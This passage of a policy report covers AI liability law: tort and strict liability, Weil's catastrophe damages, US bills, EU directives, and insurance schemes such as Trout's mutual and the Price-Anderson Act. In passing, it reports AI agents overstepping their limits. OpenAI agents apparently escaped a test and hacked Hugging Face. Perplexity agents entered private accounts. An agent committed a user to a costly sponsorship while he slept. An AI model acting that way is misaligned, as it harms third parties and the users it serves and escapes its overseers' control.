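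Federal hacking law raises a similar problem. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* reports that no court has decided how to judge intent when an AI program breaks in by itself. In August, an appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under the act against Perplexity, whose agents had entered private customer accounts. Those agents were working for human users, so the decision offers little guidance on agents that escape from a test.

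Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI, but others have. On 29 September the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology asked a San Francisco court to prohibit OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group relies on California's anti-hacking law and AB 316, and is not asking for damages. To establish its right to sue, the group claims that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. If the court rejects that claim, the case could end without a ruling on OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI says the lawsuit is "completely without merit".

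On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and deceiving the public about safety. He does not need to show that the Hugging Face breach cost him anything. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits it made from them. Surrendering profits could cost OpenAI far more than Hugging Face's repairs. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

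### Contract terms that shift responsibility to customers

Contracts can limit what a developer owes its customers. Standard terms commonly cap the damages a customer can recover, prohibit dangerous uses and make the customer responsible for checking the model's answers. Business contracts may also include an indemnity, in which the customer promises to repay the developer if the customer's use of the model leads to a claim by someone else.

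A customer can also have to pay when an AI agent exceeds its instructions. Yao recounts how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The organisers threatened to bar him when he could not pay, and he later paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

These terms do not bind people who never agreed to them. If an AI agent damages a stranger's computers, the stranger can still sue the developer, whatever the customer signed. An indemnity may let the developer recover the money from the customer, but it is worth little if the customer is a small company and the loss is very large. The indemnity can also weaken the developer's reason to take care, even though the developer usually knows more about the model than the customer does.

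### The limits of tort law, and the case for keeping it

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one. Tracing a harm to its source is difficult, as Hugging Face found, and even harder when several companies stand between the developer and the victim.

Judges sometimes limit liability they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate", so a developer may not have to pay for all of a very large loss even if it could afford to. Some widespread harms fall outside tort law. For example, AI-generated propaganda might distort an election without causing any voter an injury that a court would recognise.

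Lawsuits can also take years or even decades, and most viable claims settle before a court issues a judgment that could guide other companies. Garcia's case lasted 15 months and produced no verdict. Any judgment in the coordinated cases will concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from its consumer app in February 2026.

Another weakness of liability is that the developers who most underestimate their models' dangers will also expect the fewest lawsuits, and so may release models fastest. A safety rule constrains them regardless of what they believe.

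Van der Merwe and colleagues would still keep tort law alongside regulation. A court can judge each accident on its own facts and consider precautions that no regulator had thought to require. Companies may find it harder to influence courts in many states than one agency. Damages make it more expensive to break a safety rule, which helps when a regulator cannot easily detect violations. As in Shavell's model, they also give companies a reason to do more than the rule requires. Liability also fills part of the gap until Congress creates a regulator.

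One lawsuit asks a court to stop further development of the most advanced AI models without waiting for a catastrophe. On 12 November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Hugging Face breach and reports of many other incidents in which AI models acted without human control. To order a halt, a judge would have to decide which models are too dangerous to develop and what would make it safe to resume, without a regulator's technical staff or a statute that sets the test.

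## Proposals to widen or narrow liability

Van der Merwe and colleagues see tort law as a supplement to regulation. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would put tort law first. In his reply to them, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), he argues that liability deals directly with the main problem, which is that developers create risks for other people.

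Weil wants frontier developers to face strict liability, a position he also defends in *Your AI Breaks It?*. The law professor Ryan Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers generally under current law, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). A legislature could impose it by statute. But strict liability would still give a developer little reason to worry about a disaster too large for anyone to pay for, which Weil addresses in a separate proposal.

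### Charging for a catastrophe before it happens

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the harm expected from AI lies in catastrophes after which compensation would not be feasible. He therefore proposes collecting damages earlier, through punitive awards in smaller cases that reach court. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so the law would have to change to allow them more widely.

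Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a way of testing AI agents carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $100 million, but no court could make the developer pay for the catastrophe. The same practice has a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident, which would do $50 million of damage and lead to a lawsuit. For the developer to face the full expected loss, that lawsuit must carry $10 billion in extra damages, because 1% of $10 billion is $100 million. In general:

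extra damages = (probability of the catastrophe × its cost) ÷ probability of the smaller case

Suppose a safeguard would halve both risks. Under ordinary strict liability, the developer would spend at most $250,000 on it, half its expected liability for the smaller accident. With the extra damages, it would spend up to $50.25 million. The developer will only spend this much if it expects the extra damages, so the rule must be clear before the first accident.

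Shavell's multiplier increases damages to make up for harmed victims who don't sue, whereas Weil's damages account for a worse accident that has not happened.

### Objections to Weil's proposal

The US Constitution might not allow such awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal treatment. The $10 billion in the example is 200 times the compensation. A limit of nine times would cut the extra damages to $450 million and the developer's expected charge from $100 million to $4.5 million. The Court also ruled in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case.

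Supporters could cite *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage. However, that case concerned oil and gas rights, and a court might not extend its reasoning to a global disaster. A statute would at least give companies fair warning, though it could not override the Constitution. A legislature could instead charge developers a $100 million fee for using the dangerous practice. The fee would avoid the limit on punitive damages, but an agency would have to estimate the risk before any accident.

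Courts would also have difficulty estimating the chance of catastrophe. If it were 1 in 100,000, the right award would be $1 billion, and if it were 1 in 1,000, the right award would be $100 billion. A jury would have no record of past catastrophes to help it decide between these figures, so it would have to choose between expert witnesses. A regulator deciding whether to allow the practice faces the same uncertainty, but only needs to judge whether the risk is too high, while a court needs a specific figure to set the award. However, the court can see how the smaller accident happened, which may reveal a good deal about the larger risk.

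A developer could also reduce its liability without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose a cheap fix cut the chance of the smaller accident from 1% to 0.1% but left the chance of catastrophe unchanged. If the award stayed at $10 billion, the developer's expected liability would fall from $100 million to $10 million, although the public would be in almost as much danger as before. Raising the award to $100 billion would bring the expected liability back to $100 million, but few companies could pay such an award.

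Weil accepts that companies might eliminate these smaller accidents, or "warning shots", while doing little about the catastrophic risk. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he proposes making the damages depend heavily on how much reducing one risk also reduces the other (the elasticity). Large extra damages would suit an accident in which an agent escaped from a test, since better containment would also make a worse escape less likely. They would make less sense after a chatbot gave bad medical advice, because fixing that might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Courts would have to estimate the elasticity as well as the probabilities. If a catastrophe came without a smaller accident first, nobody would have paid the extra damages.

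Even a correct damages award could bankrupt a start-up, so Weil's framework includes compulsory insurance, with the required cover rising as models gain potentially dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

### The cost to innovation and open models

Strict liability can discourage a useful product whose benefits go partly to people who don't pay for it. In the earlier example, a developer held back a model worth $70 million to it because the precaution and the remaining risk together cost $80 million. Suppose the model would also have given researchers and other companies $40 million of benefits that the developer could not charge for. Strict liability would then have prevented a release that made society $30 million better off.

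The problem is worse for open-weight models. A company that gives away a model's weights earns little from most of the copies, but could owe damages for harm that any of them caused. Keith (2026), in *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies*, reports from a panel in Washington that responsibility is also harder to establish when several parties have modified an open-source model. A rule that always held the original developer liable would make claims simpler for victims, but it would give people who remove a model's safeguards less reason to prevent harm.

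Paying for the wider benefits directly, for example with research grants, while still charging developers for the harm would fit Weil's approach. An exemption for open models would subsidise dangerous releases as much as safe ones. Liability also has an advantage over licensing here, because developers whose models turn out to be safe pay little in damages. But a start-up may not be able to wait for its model to prove safe if its investors or insurers expect serious harm.

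In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026) published a summary of a model state bill that would apply strict liability more narrowly. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm that their models caused, and victims would not have to prove that a model was defective. Ordinary software companies, university researchers, start-ups and users would be exempt. These exemptions would limit the effect on innovation, but the bill would concentrate liability on the accidents for which developers are least likely to be able to pay. Weil's extra damages are meant to address this problem.

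### Bills in Congress

Federal politicians of both parties have proposed widening liability. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) confirms that no federal statute covered liability for AI agents in November 2026. The four main proposals differ most in what a victim would have to prove. In the table, a deployer is a business that uses an AI system, and an operator is whoever runs an agent.

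| | AI LEAD Act | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act | Blackburn's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2025 | October 2026 | October 2026 | March 2026 |
| Who is liable | Developers, and deployers who alter or misuse a system | Developers and operators of AI agents | Developers | Developers, and deployers who substantially alter or misuse a system |
| Standard | Defective product, lack of reasonable care or broken warranty | For developers, no reasonable safeguards despite reason to know of hacking ability; for operators, knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage | Liability even with reasonable care | Negligence, strict liability or broken warranty |
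| Who may sue | Injured people, federal and state attorneys general | Victims of hacking, federal and state attorneys general | Injured people, including outsiders | Injured people, state attorneys general |
| Main remedies | Damages | Damages, court orders, criminal penalties | Damages | Damages, and federal enforcement of duties for chatbots |

#### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products nationwide. Plaintiffs would then no longer depend on rulings like the one in Garcia's case. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists claims under the bill for defective design, failure to warn, broken warranties and strict liability. A deployer could ask a court to be dismissed from a case if the developer was available and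 solvent.

If a developer broke a safety rule, the bill would automatically treat its product as defective with respect to the danger the rule was meant to prevent. Obeying the rule would count only as evidence in the developer's favour. Bexis (2025), writing on a legal blog about drugs and medical devices, calls this provision biased, but it preserves the incentive in Shavell's model for a company to do more than a regulator requires. Bexis's stronger objection is that the bill's single category of "defective condition" leaves courts to work out what a defect in software is. For example, it is unclear whether a model that gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations is defective.

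According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the bill would also apply to any lawsuit begun after enactment, even if the harm occurred earlier. This would help victims but could not improve precautions that a company had already chosen. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that states could keep stronger protections, because the bill would override only state laws that conflict with it.

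Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that this bill and another of Hawley's would set back American AI and the economy. The magazine is libertarian and opposes most new regulation, but the bills could still do harm, particularly to small developers facing claims under both federal and state law.

#### The AI Agent Accountability Act

After the Hugging Face breach, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed a bill to amend the federal hacking law and close its gap over intent. MeriTalk reports that developers could face civil and criminal liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Murphy said executives would have to develop AI responsibly "or face prison time".

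Hawley's plan, described in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, would also hold users partly responsible. Prosecutors could charge those who knowingly deployed an agent and allowed it to crash systems or steal data.

If this bill had been law in July, a case against OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face would have depended on whether its safeguards were reasonable, much as a negligence claim would. Nobody would have needed to show that OpenAI wanted the attack. OpenAI knew that its agents might be able to hack, because it was testing that ability. The bill would mainly add a federal claim, a role for attorneys general and possible prison sentences. It would not cover a model that helped someone make a pathogen, however careless the developer had been.

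#### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act on 7 October. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. It comes closest to Weil's idea of strict liability because, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Under the bill, Hugging Face would still have had to prove that OpenAI's agents caused its losses, but not that OpenAI had failed to take reasonable care.

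The draft by Trahan, who sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, may get more attention after January, when her party takes control of both houses. President Trump could veto the bill, and senior Democrats have other ideas. The leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate framework for catastrophic risks on the day Trahan published her draft (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

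#### Senator Blackburn's draft

The broadest proposal is a draft bill of nearly 300 pages from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It covers financial loss, damaged reputations and psychological anguish as well as physical injury. Plaintiffs in product cases would not have to show that a safer design was available if the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable" (Stone, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*). If a developer and a deployer both contributed to the harm, the victim could recover the whole loss from either, so the bankruptcy of one would be less likely to leave the victim without full compensation.

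Blackburn's draft bill would also repeal Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from most claims over what their users post, two years after the bill passed. The repeal would affect social media companies far more than it would affect a dispute about an escaped agent, and it gives the draft opponents who have little interest in frontier AI. Blackburn had not formally introduced the bill when Stone wrote in late March.

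Both Blackburn's draft and the AI LEAD Act would limit contract terms that shift responsibility to customers. Such terms are still spreading. Dickinson Wright describes updated terms from one of the biggest AI providers that make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

None of the four proposals, as their sponsors and these commentators describe them, includes Weil's extra damages for catastrophic risk.

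### The White House's position

The Trump administration favours liability in principle. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that creators "are liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc reports that Bessent and David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, think existing liability law works better than new rules would. On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm.

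Weil doubts that existing law is enough. He warned that an AI agent might do something that would be a crime for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The administration's legislative framework would leave some of this gap open. According to The Fulcrum's summary, the administration opposes open-ended liability and holds that developers should not be liable for other people's misuse of their tools. A developer would then have less financial reason to stop a model from helping terrorists, even though it may be the only company able to do so. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects the administration's reliance on liability to lead to conflicts over who pays.

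### Liability shields

Other proposals would protect developers from lawsuits if they disclosed more about their models. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced such a bill in 2025. PYMNTS reports that developers would get immunity only if they published key design specifications and a model card, which describes a model's abilities and limitations. The immunity would apply when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers used the model. This condition makes some sense for professionals, because a doctor who knows a model's weaknesses can check its answers, but reading a model card would not protect a stranger whose computer an AI agent attacks.

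Democratic state senator Bill Cunningham introduced Illinois Senate Bill 3444 on 4 February 2026. It would have protected frontier developers from civil liability for "critical harms", which include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion. According to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026), which draws on a WIRED report, the protection would have applied only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports.

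OpenAI publicly backed the bill in April. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) describes this as a shift, because the company had previously focused on opposing restrictive bills. The article also reports that critics considered the measure unusually permissive.

The critics have a strong case. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk, so the shield would have covered ordinary carelessness. In the earlier example of a $10 billion accident, a developer protected by the Illinois bill could have published its reports, skipped the $60 million precaution that would have prevented $80 million of expected harm, and owed nothing unless a court considered the omission reckless.

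The threshold would also have had the odd effect of removing liability for the most serious harm. A careless developer that caused $900 million of property damage could have owed all of it, while one that caused $1.1 billion could have owed nothing.

The best argument for a shield is that it may encourage candour, since developers would have less reason to fear that their own records would help a plaintiff. Damages are also a poor way to compensate for a disaster that would bankrupt the company. But under the Illinois bill, a frank report of a danger could still have helped to prove that the developer knew about it and was reckless, so a cautious lawyer would have advised the company to write vaguely.

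The shield would not have helped OpenAI with most of the lawsuits it already faced over suicides and other deaths, since each of those cases involves far fewer than 100 people. Cunningham's bill had reached the Illinois Senate's committee on AI and social media when OpenAI endorsed it, but the state adopted a separate measure by Representative Daniel Didech as its AI safety law. Other proposals would protect developers only if an outside body certified their precautions, which is a stricter condition than publishing a report.

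### Europe's two directives

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed changing both main kinds of liability, with an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, the European counterpart of negligence, and a revised Product Liability Directive for claims over defective products. A directive sets rules that each EU country must write into its own law.

The AI Liability Directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, a court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that this fault caused what the system did. The company could have tried to rebut this. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it. Victims who bring claims based on fault therefore still face different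 rules of evidence in each EU country.

The revised Product Liability Directive survived, and it covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. The maker can also be liable for a defect that it introduced in an update or left in place by failing to supply a needed security update.

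The directive's rules on evidence matter most for AI. Suppose a patient is injured after following a chatbot's advice to stop taking a medicine. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, such as its tests of the chatbot's medical answers. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. Such disclosure is a larger change in much of Europe than it would be in the United States, where plaintiffs can already demand extensive evidence from defendants.

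The court must presume that the chatbot was defective in any of these situations:

- The developer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of harm.
- The patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

If the patient proves a defect and her injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must also presume that the defect caused the injury. If the technology is so complicated that she would still face excessive difficulty after seeing the evidence, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court will presume it. The developer can rebut these presumptions. Bexis notes that the AI LEAD Act is harsher on this point, because breaking a safety rule would establish a defect instead of merely creating a presumption.

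Developers can still escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under their control. Because nobody can fully predict how a frontier model will behave, this defence could defeat claims over the most surprising failures, although the directive lets individual countries restrict it. According to *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined*, it is unsettled how courts will apply such rules to the failures of AI agents.

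The directive also leaves out much of the harm at issue in frontier AI. Only natural persons can claim, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost or corrupted data. The directive does not cover property or data used only for professional purposes. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable. The directive also may not cover a model that escapes from an internal test, because its developer has not put it on the market. A European company in Hugging Face's position would have to sue under its own country's fault-based liability law, without the help the withdrawn directive might have given.

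## Insurance and the limits of what a company can pay

Wider liability can change a developer's behaviour only if the developer or its insurer could pay the damages. In the earlier example of a $10 billion accident, a company needed more than $7.5 billion in assets before strict liability gave it a financial reason to take the precaution. The richest frontier developers now have many times that amount, but they could not pay for the worst accidents they warn about.

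### What the developers could pay

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a December 2025 article by Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, examines whether developers could survive a $20 billion bill. Trout thinks no company could buy more liability cover than that on the commercial market. He concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, but that the bill might bankrupt many start-ups. Anthropic and OpenAI might avoid bankruptcy by raising more money from investors.

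Both have since become much richer. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), which draws on the company's amended securities filing, reports that Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts Anthropic's proceeds from going public in November at about $79.4 billion. OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly, so its figures come from press reports. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026) reports that OpenAI held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September.

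| Loss | Share of Anthropic's $211 billion, including the share sale | Share of OpenAI's $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.5% | 1% |
| $20 billion | 9% | 20% |
| $100 billion | 47% | 100% |
| $1 trillion | Nearly 5 times its cash | 10 times its cash |

Both companies need much of this money for other things. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing, with about $70 billion due within a year. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter on revenue of about $17 billion. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), while Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) relays a Financial Times estimate of $13.5 billion. OpenAI is on track to use up another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI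 expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). If either company went bankrupt, accident victims would generally have to share what was left with its suppliers and other unsecured creditors.

A company might raise more money by selling shares. Anthropic's market value reached about $2 trillion on its first day of trading. But an accident that did $100 billion of damage would probably make the share price fall steeply, just when the company needed to raise the money.

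The leading developers could therefore pay for a loss of $1 billion, or even $20 billion. Whether they could pay for a $100 billion loss depends on the company and its investors, and a $1 trillion loss would exceed even Alphabet's net assets as Trout describes them. Much smaller losses would exhaust the funds of smaller developers.

This shortfall weakens the incentive to prevent the largest accidents. In the earlier example of a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, a safeguard that halved the risk was worth $50 million to society. A developer with $200 billion to lose would spend at most $10 million on it, since it would bear only a fifth of the loss.

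### What insurers cover, and what they exclude

Developers already buy insurance, including general liability, cyber and "errors and omissions" (professional mistakes) policies. Trout reports that brokers expected these to pay for most of the AI accidents seen so far, such as false answers from a chatbot. They would pay for little of a catastrophe, because standard policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any single claim.

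AI companies' insurance cover is also small compared with their risks. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Semafor reported that Anthropic planned to pay part of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors from its own funds. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A captive can set money aside for claims, but the parent company still bears the loss.

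National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning in its securities filing that no single insurer may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may not either.

Insurers are reducing their exposure to ordinary AI accidents. Courts tend to read an ambiguous policy in the policyholder's favour, so insurers that want to avoid AI claims have to exclude them expressly. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. These exclusions matter most to businesses that use AI. If an AI provider makes a business responsible for the model's mistakes, the business's insurer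 may now refuse to pay for them too.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that for many American businesses an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. That effect is not yet visible in demand for AI. In September 2026, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 a year, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

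A few specialist insurers and start-ups, including Armilla AI, Testudo and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), are developing dedicated AI cover. A customer-service chatbot is easier for them to insure than the most capable models. Pocock points out in *Anthropic fourth way restricted AI models challenge insurers* that when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because of its hacking ability, it also excluded people whom reinsurers (the companies that insure insurers) rely on to evaluate the model.

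### How an insurer can act as a regulator

An insurer loses money when its customers have accidents, so it has a reason to make them more careful. It can charge risky customers more, inspect them, require particular precautions, or refuse to cover them. It can also make customers pay the first part of any loss, and reject claims from those that broke the policy's terms. Some insurers also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws. Trout gives the example of car insurers campaigning for compulsory airbags.

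Insurance can also make customers less careful, because somebody else will pay for part of the harm. Economists call this moral hazard. In the example of the $10 billion accident, the $60 million precaution saves an uninsured developer $80 million under strict liability. If the developer buys $5 billion of cover at a price that doesn't depend on the precaution, it bears only half of the loss. The precaution then saves the developer $40 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer skips it.

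An insurer that could verify a developer's precautions would restore the incentive to take them by cutting the premium, but this would only reverse the loss of incentive that insurance caused. To make the public safer than it would be without insurance, insurers must also correct some other reason why developers take too little care.

Insurance also depends on the courts. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a California policy report, argues that insurance probably won't work without liability behind it, because a developer that owes nothing for an accident has no liability to insure against. The liability shields that some legislators have proposed would therefore leave both insurers and victims in a weaker position.

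### Trout's case for a compulsory mutual

The first step in Trout's framework is to look for reasons why companies take too little care, and the second is to ask whether insurers would have the means and the motive to correct them.

He was surprised to find that the inability to pay damages in full was not the main problem among large AI developers. He gives more weight to the race for market share, the overconfidence of founders, and the cost of safety research, which a developer must pay upfront even though rivals can copy the results. One insurer covering all the leading developers would benefit whenever research made any of them safer, so it would have more reason than any single developer to fund that research. A post for the Institute for Law & AI makes the same argument about fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, and a company that insures the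 whole street gains from all of that protection.

Insurance also makes companies pay now for losses that may be far off. A manager who expects to leave in three years may ignore an accident likely to happen once in a century, but still has to pay this year's premium. Insurers themselves must plan for rare events. European rules require them to hold enough capital to be 99.5% confident of surviving all reasonably foreseeable risks over a year.

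Competing insurers may underprice a new risk to win customers, then wait to learn its cost from claims. Under negligence, what a company owes depends largely on the industry's normal practice, so a single insurer for the whole industry could save money by keeping that practice undemanding. Strict liability removes this incentive, which is another argument for Weil's approach.

Trout concludes that a law requiring insurance could help or achieve almost nothing, depending on its design.

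| | The mandate Trout rejects | The mandate he recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harm covered | A wide range, mostly small accidents | Named catastrophes, including those that insurers normally exclude |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including captives | Only insurers with strong credit ratings, and no captives |

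Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the insured amount. He expects the market to fail above about $500 million. He therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. The mutual could borrow engineers from its members and return any surplus to them. If the developers refused, governments could make insurance companies pool their money and offer the cover jointly, probably at a higher price.

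The leading companies could afford this. At a premium of 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, slightly more than Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter. But if five developers shared a $2 billion loss equally, each would pay only $400 million, which is a modest reason to confront a careless rival. And $2 billion would cover only 2% of a $100 billion loss. The mutual would improve safety mainly through its power to inspect developers and its research, rather than through the money it could pay out.

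Trout has an interest in the outcome, since AIUC could gain from a larger role for insurance. He states, though, that AIUC did not fund the research, and the monopoly he proposes would leave little room for competing insurers. He and AIUC's co-founders, Dattani and Kvist, have also argued for AI insurance in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*.

### The warning from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to expand the market, hoping that insurers would reward companies for better security. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, found that it did little to protect computer systems.

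Insurers relied on questionnaires instead of technical inspections. A customer could truthfully report that it encrypted its data even if it did so badly, or that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) even if some old accounts lacked it. Because insurers could not measure security well, most set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so spending more on security did little to lower a customer's premium.

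Better inspections would have cost insurers money and annoyed customers, who could go to a competitor. In a second article, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff write that insurers also failed to learn from past claims. The lawyers that insurers supplied after an attack sometimes kept details of the victim's precautions out of the record, in case somebody used them in court. When ransomware claims surged in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums.

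Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with AI, except for visible and frequent accidents such as crashes by driverless cars. Insurers have little data on AI accidents, few technical staff and no agreed list of effective safeguards. Many of their customers also depend on the same few models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer rules that require companies to report incidents and test their systems. The US passed a law on reporting cyber incidents only in 2022, after policymakers had hoped for years that insurers would collect the data.

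By contrast, Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Trout adds that insurers can require a precaution even when they cannot price it, and that even crude premiums based on company size discourage companies from releasing products too widely. He also points out that cyber insurance has mostly been profitable, with claims taking only 32.4% of premiums in 2017 despite two major attacks. This shows that insurers could predict their total losses, as Schwarcz and Wolff largely accept, but it is not evidence that customers became more secure.

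The record of cyber insurance is strong evidence against leaving AI safety to a competitive insurance market. It is weaker evidence against Trout's mutual, which would have only a handful of customers to inspect and no competitor to undercut it. But its inspectors would face the same uncertainty about which precautions work.

### The Price-Anderson Act

A government can combine compulsory insurance, shared payments and a limit on liability, as the United States does for nuclear power. In the 1950s, electricity companies would not build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not cover a large accident alone. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to solve both problems, and in 2024 extended it to the end of 2065.

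The Act channels claims to the reactor's operator. The operator's policy covers anyone who is liable for an accident, including the companies that supplied the plant, so victims don't have to work out which company was at fault. After a serious release of radiation, the operator also gives up most of its usual legal defences.

The money comes in two layers:

- The operator must carry $500 million of private insurance for each large plant site. A pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers, provides it.
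- If the damage exceeds that, every operator in the country pays up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, in instalments of at most about $25 million a year. With around 95 reactors, this raises about $15 billion.

A surcharge of up to 5% on the second layer brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, although the Act commits Congress to consider how to compensate the remaining victims.

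Operators have never had to pay into the second layer. Insurers paid about $71 million after Three Mile Island, well within the first layer's limit. Trout notes that the pool's members have gradually kept more of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers, which suggests growing confidence in their pricing. But there have been too few accidents to check whether the price is right.

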